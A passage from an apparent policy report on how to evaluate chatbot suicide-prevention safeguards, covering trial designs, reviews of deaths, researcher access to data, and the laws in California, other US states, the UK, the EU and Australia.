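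For a chatbot, a staged rollout can create the comparison. If a company gave a new policy to a random tenth of 900 million accounts each week for ten weeks, the accounts still waiting would add up to about 78 million person-years. That is enough to detect a 5% fall in deaths, but only if the fall appears within weeks. If the company released the policy country by country, researchers could combine the comparison with a time series. *Outcome Evaluation of a Multimodal Suicide Prevention Program Designed Through International Collaboration*, a study protocol, gives a template. It compares one region in Quebec and one in Brittany with similar areas without the programme in the same jurisdictions, using suicide deaths and attempts from national health databases.

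Suicide rates for each method could show whether a fall in deaths fits the pattern expected from withholding information. If withholding works, deaths by little-known methods should fall more than deaths by well-known ones. A general improvement in how the chatbot treats distressed people would be more likely to lower both. To check this, researchers would need to know when the company began to withhold each kind of detail, and they would have to keep that record private.

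Checks for substitution are the hardest to carry over to chatbots. *Methodologies Employed in Economic Evaluation of Suicide Prevention Interventions* counts switching to a later time as substitution, along with switching to another method or place. In three of the studies it reviewed, researchers had to assume how much switching would occur. One study assumed complete switching, another a little, and the third none. People refused by one chatbot can open another within seconds, and the first company's logs show only that they left. Researchers could ask consenting users where they went next. Counting deaths by every method for at least a year would also show whether the policy had saved lives or only moved the risk elsewhere.

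### Whether it is right to randomise a safety feature

Withholding a safeguard from half of users is hard to defend if the company knows it works, and those users may be in no state to consent. But companies seldom know whether a safeguard works, and they change their chatbots' replies to people in crisis anyway. If they change the replies for everyone at once, nobody learns whether the change did harm.

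Randomising seems acceptable when both groups get replies that meet the current standard and experts disagree about which is better. In one arm, the chatbot could repeat a crisis number, and in the other it could ask what makes it hard to call. In the trial with the Mississippi National Guard, both groups likewise had a conversation and only the subject differed. No arm should supply method information. An independent board should review the results as they come in and have the power to stop the trial.

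Three designs avoid withholding a safeguard from anyone who wants or needs it:

- **Random order.** If a company can't switch everyone over at once, it can draw lots for who goes first.
- **Random invitations.** Everyone can name a trusted contact, but the app reminds a random half during a calm conversation. Researchers then compare everyone who got a reminder with everyone who didn't, because people who act on a reminder differ from those who ignore it. If reminders raise the share who name a contact from 2% to 10%, only 8 in 100 people are affected, and the study needs about 156 times as many people as one that could assign contacts directly.
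- **The classifier's threshold.** Conversations that score just above the threshold for a help banner closely resemble those just below it. Comparing what happens to the two sets shows the banner's effect on borderline cases, provided that the company keeps the scores of conversations it didn't flag.

### Reviewing individual deaths

A review of a death could show what went wrong in a particular conversation, which statistics can't. Reviewers could check whether the chatbot asked about suicide, whether a banner appeared, and whether an earlier disclosure had dropped out of the record. Missing data have limited such reviews. In the UK study of suicides among 10- to 19-year-olds, more than two thirds of cases lacked usable evidence about internet use.

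California has begun to address this for children. From July 2027, Adam's Law (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) applies when a company knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot. The company must tell a parent if practicable, and keep for at least three years any conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it. It must also keep these records after warning a parent of an imminent threat. The provision doesn't mention the model version, the system prompt or the classifier's scores, and without them a reviewer could see a bad reply but have no way to find its cause.

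*Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026), written by two UK ministers, describes an amendment that would require coroners in England and Wales to notify Ofcom of reported deaths of children aged five or over. Coroners would have to do so within five working days, unless they were satisfied that online data was irrelevant. Ofcom would then order services to preserve the child's data. Regulations will set which kinds of service receive these orders automatically, so chatbots may or may not be included.

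Reviews of deaths can't establish how often people die after being shown a crisis line. If 20 of 25 people who died had been shown one, that wouldn't mean crisis lines fail, because nobody knows how many others saw the number and lived. Reviewers could learn more by comparing each person who died with several living users who had written similar messages and agreed to take part. They should also include deaths that never reach court, since families who sue may differ from those who don't.

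### Independent access to data

A company that studies its own policy has a reason to publish favourable results first. Outside researchers can do some testing without the company's help. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* reports tests of live companion apps, run through their public interfaces with invented conversations and no help from the companies. Such tests can find dangerous replies, but they can't show what happens to real users. To study that, researchers need a secure setting in which they can analyse the company's records without copying them, a plan published in advance, and the right to publish whatever they find.

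According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of Adam's Law would have given qualified researchers anonymised, combined audit data and required the Attorney General to publish a yearly report. The law that passed includes neither provision, although GovBuddy's summary of the bill still mentions the report.

### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is the state's main rule for adults as well as children. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and publish details of the protocol. Anyone injured by a violation can sue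 for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

From 1 July 2027, operators must also report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year. The report contains only the number of crisis-referral notices in the previous calendar year and a description of the operator's protocols. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation, but as Daily Journal points out, the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. The law also requires protocols that prohibit a chatbot response "about suicidal ideation or actions". Read literally, this requirement could discourage chatbots from asking users directly about suicide, as clinicians recommend.

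Adam's Law adds duties for users under 18, most of them from July 2027. Companies must assess risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and large companies must have an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that. When a child makes a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the law lets a company choose between notifying a linked parent and connecting the child directly to a crisis line, although Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents. The full audit reports are confidential once the Attorney General has them, and the public gets a high-level summary.

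Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all 12 state companion chatbot laws, including California's, require operators to detect suicidal ideation and refer the user to help. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Oregon's law requires companies to use clinical best practice to decide how to respond when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Because the laws start on different dates, they could serve as a natural staged rollout, but only if companies apply each law solely in its own state.

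Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026) found no federal statute in force in late October. The House passed a child online safety package in June (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). A Senate committee later advanced four competing proposals covering addictive design and chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Another pending bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, would create a federal framework for chatbots used by children.

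| Place | Position in early December 2026 | What companies must record or report |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 243 in force, with yearly reports from July 2027. Most of Adam's Law starts that month | Number of referral notices, protocols, risk assessments and some children's conversations |
| Other US states | New York and Hawaii in force, nine more from 2027 | Protocols, which some states require companies to publish |
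| US federal | Bills pending | No chatbot-specific duty yet |
| United Kingdom | Many chatbots outside the Online Safety Act | No suicide reporting duty for those chatbots |
| European Union | AI Act partly in force | Serious incidents involving the most capable models |
| Australia | Digital Duty of Care passed on 25 November | Risk assessments |

Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* explains that the UK's Online Safety Act doesn't cover chatbots that don't let users interact with each other, don't search websites or databases and don't generate pornography. Ministers can now bring these chatbots under the Act through regulations. In October 2026, *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026) still described the Act as applying to user-to-user and search services.

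The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths that an AI system directly or indirectly led to, to the European Commission's AI Office. Someone must first judge that the chatbot contributed, so reports will probably cover the most obvious cases and miss many others. The closest existing precedent for independent access is the Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines. It covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates the service as a very large platform or search engine.

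Australia's Parliament passed its Digital Duty of Care law on 25 November, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms* reports that the bill covered social media, games, apps and AI chatbots, with penalties of up to A$109.2 million. The lower house added protections for children against chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence. The first powers to take effect cover apps that generate fake nude images and the removal of harmful material, so the law's effect on suicide policies is still to come.

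### What the required figures would reveal

California's yearly count of referral notices is the only required figure that could be compared across companies, but it would not show whether a policy affected self-harm or deaths. Suppose an operator reports 1 million notices one year and 1.5 million the next. More people may have been in distress, the company may have gained users, or it may have made its classifier more sensitive. Improvements in safety could move the count in either direction, because better detection raises it and fewer crises lower it.

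The count also depends on how often a model repeats a referral. In the test by Nepal and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept referring a reluctant user through almost ten refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after one. If every referral counts as a notice, the same conversation would add about 11 to Google's total and one to Anthropic's.

Yearly figures are also too sparse for a time series. Collecting eight before a policy change and eight after it would take 16 years, while monthly figures would take 16 months. To be useful, the monthly figures would also need to come with the number of people who received a notice, the total number of users, the dates of any changes to the detector, and the share of true cases that the detector missed in a random sample. None of this would identify anyone, but the law limits the report to the items it lists, so the office could not require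 the additional information without an amendment. Even these fuller figures would cover only what the chatbot did. Hospital visits and deaths would still be in separate records, and none of these laws requires anyone to link them.
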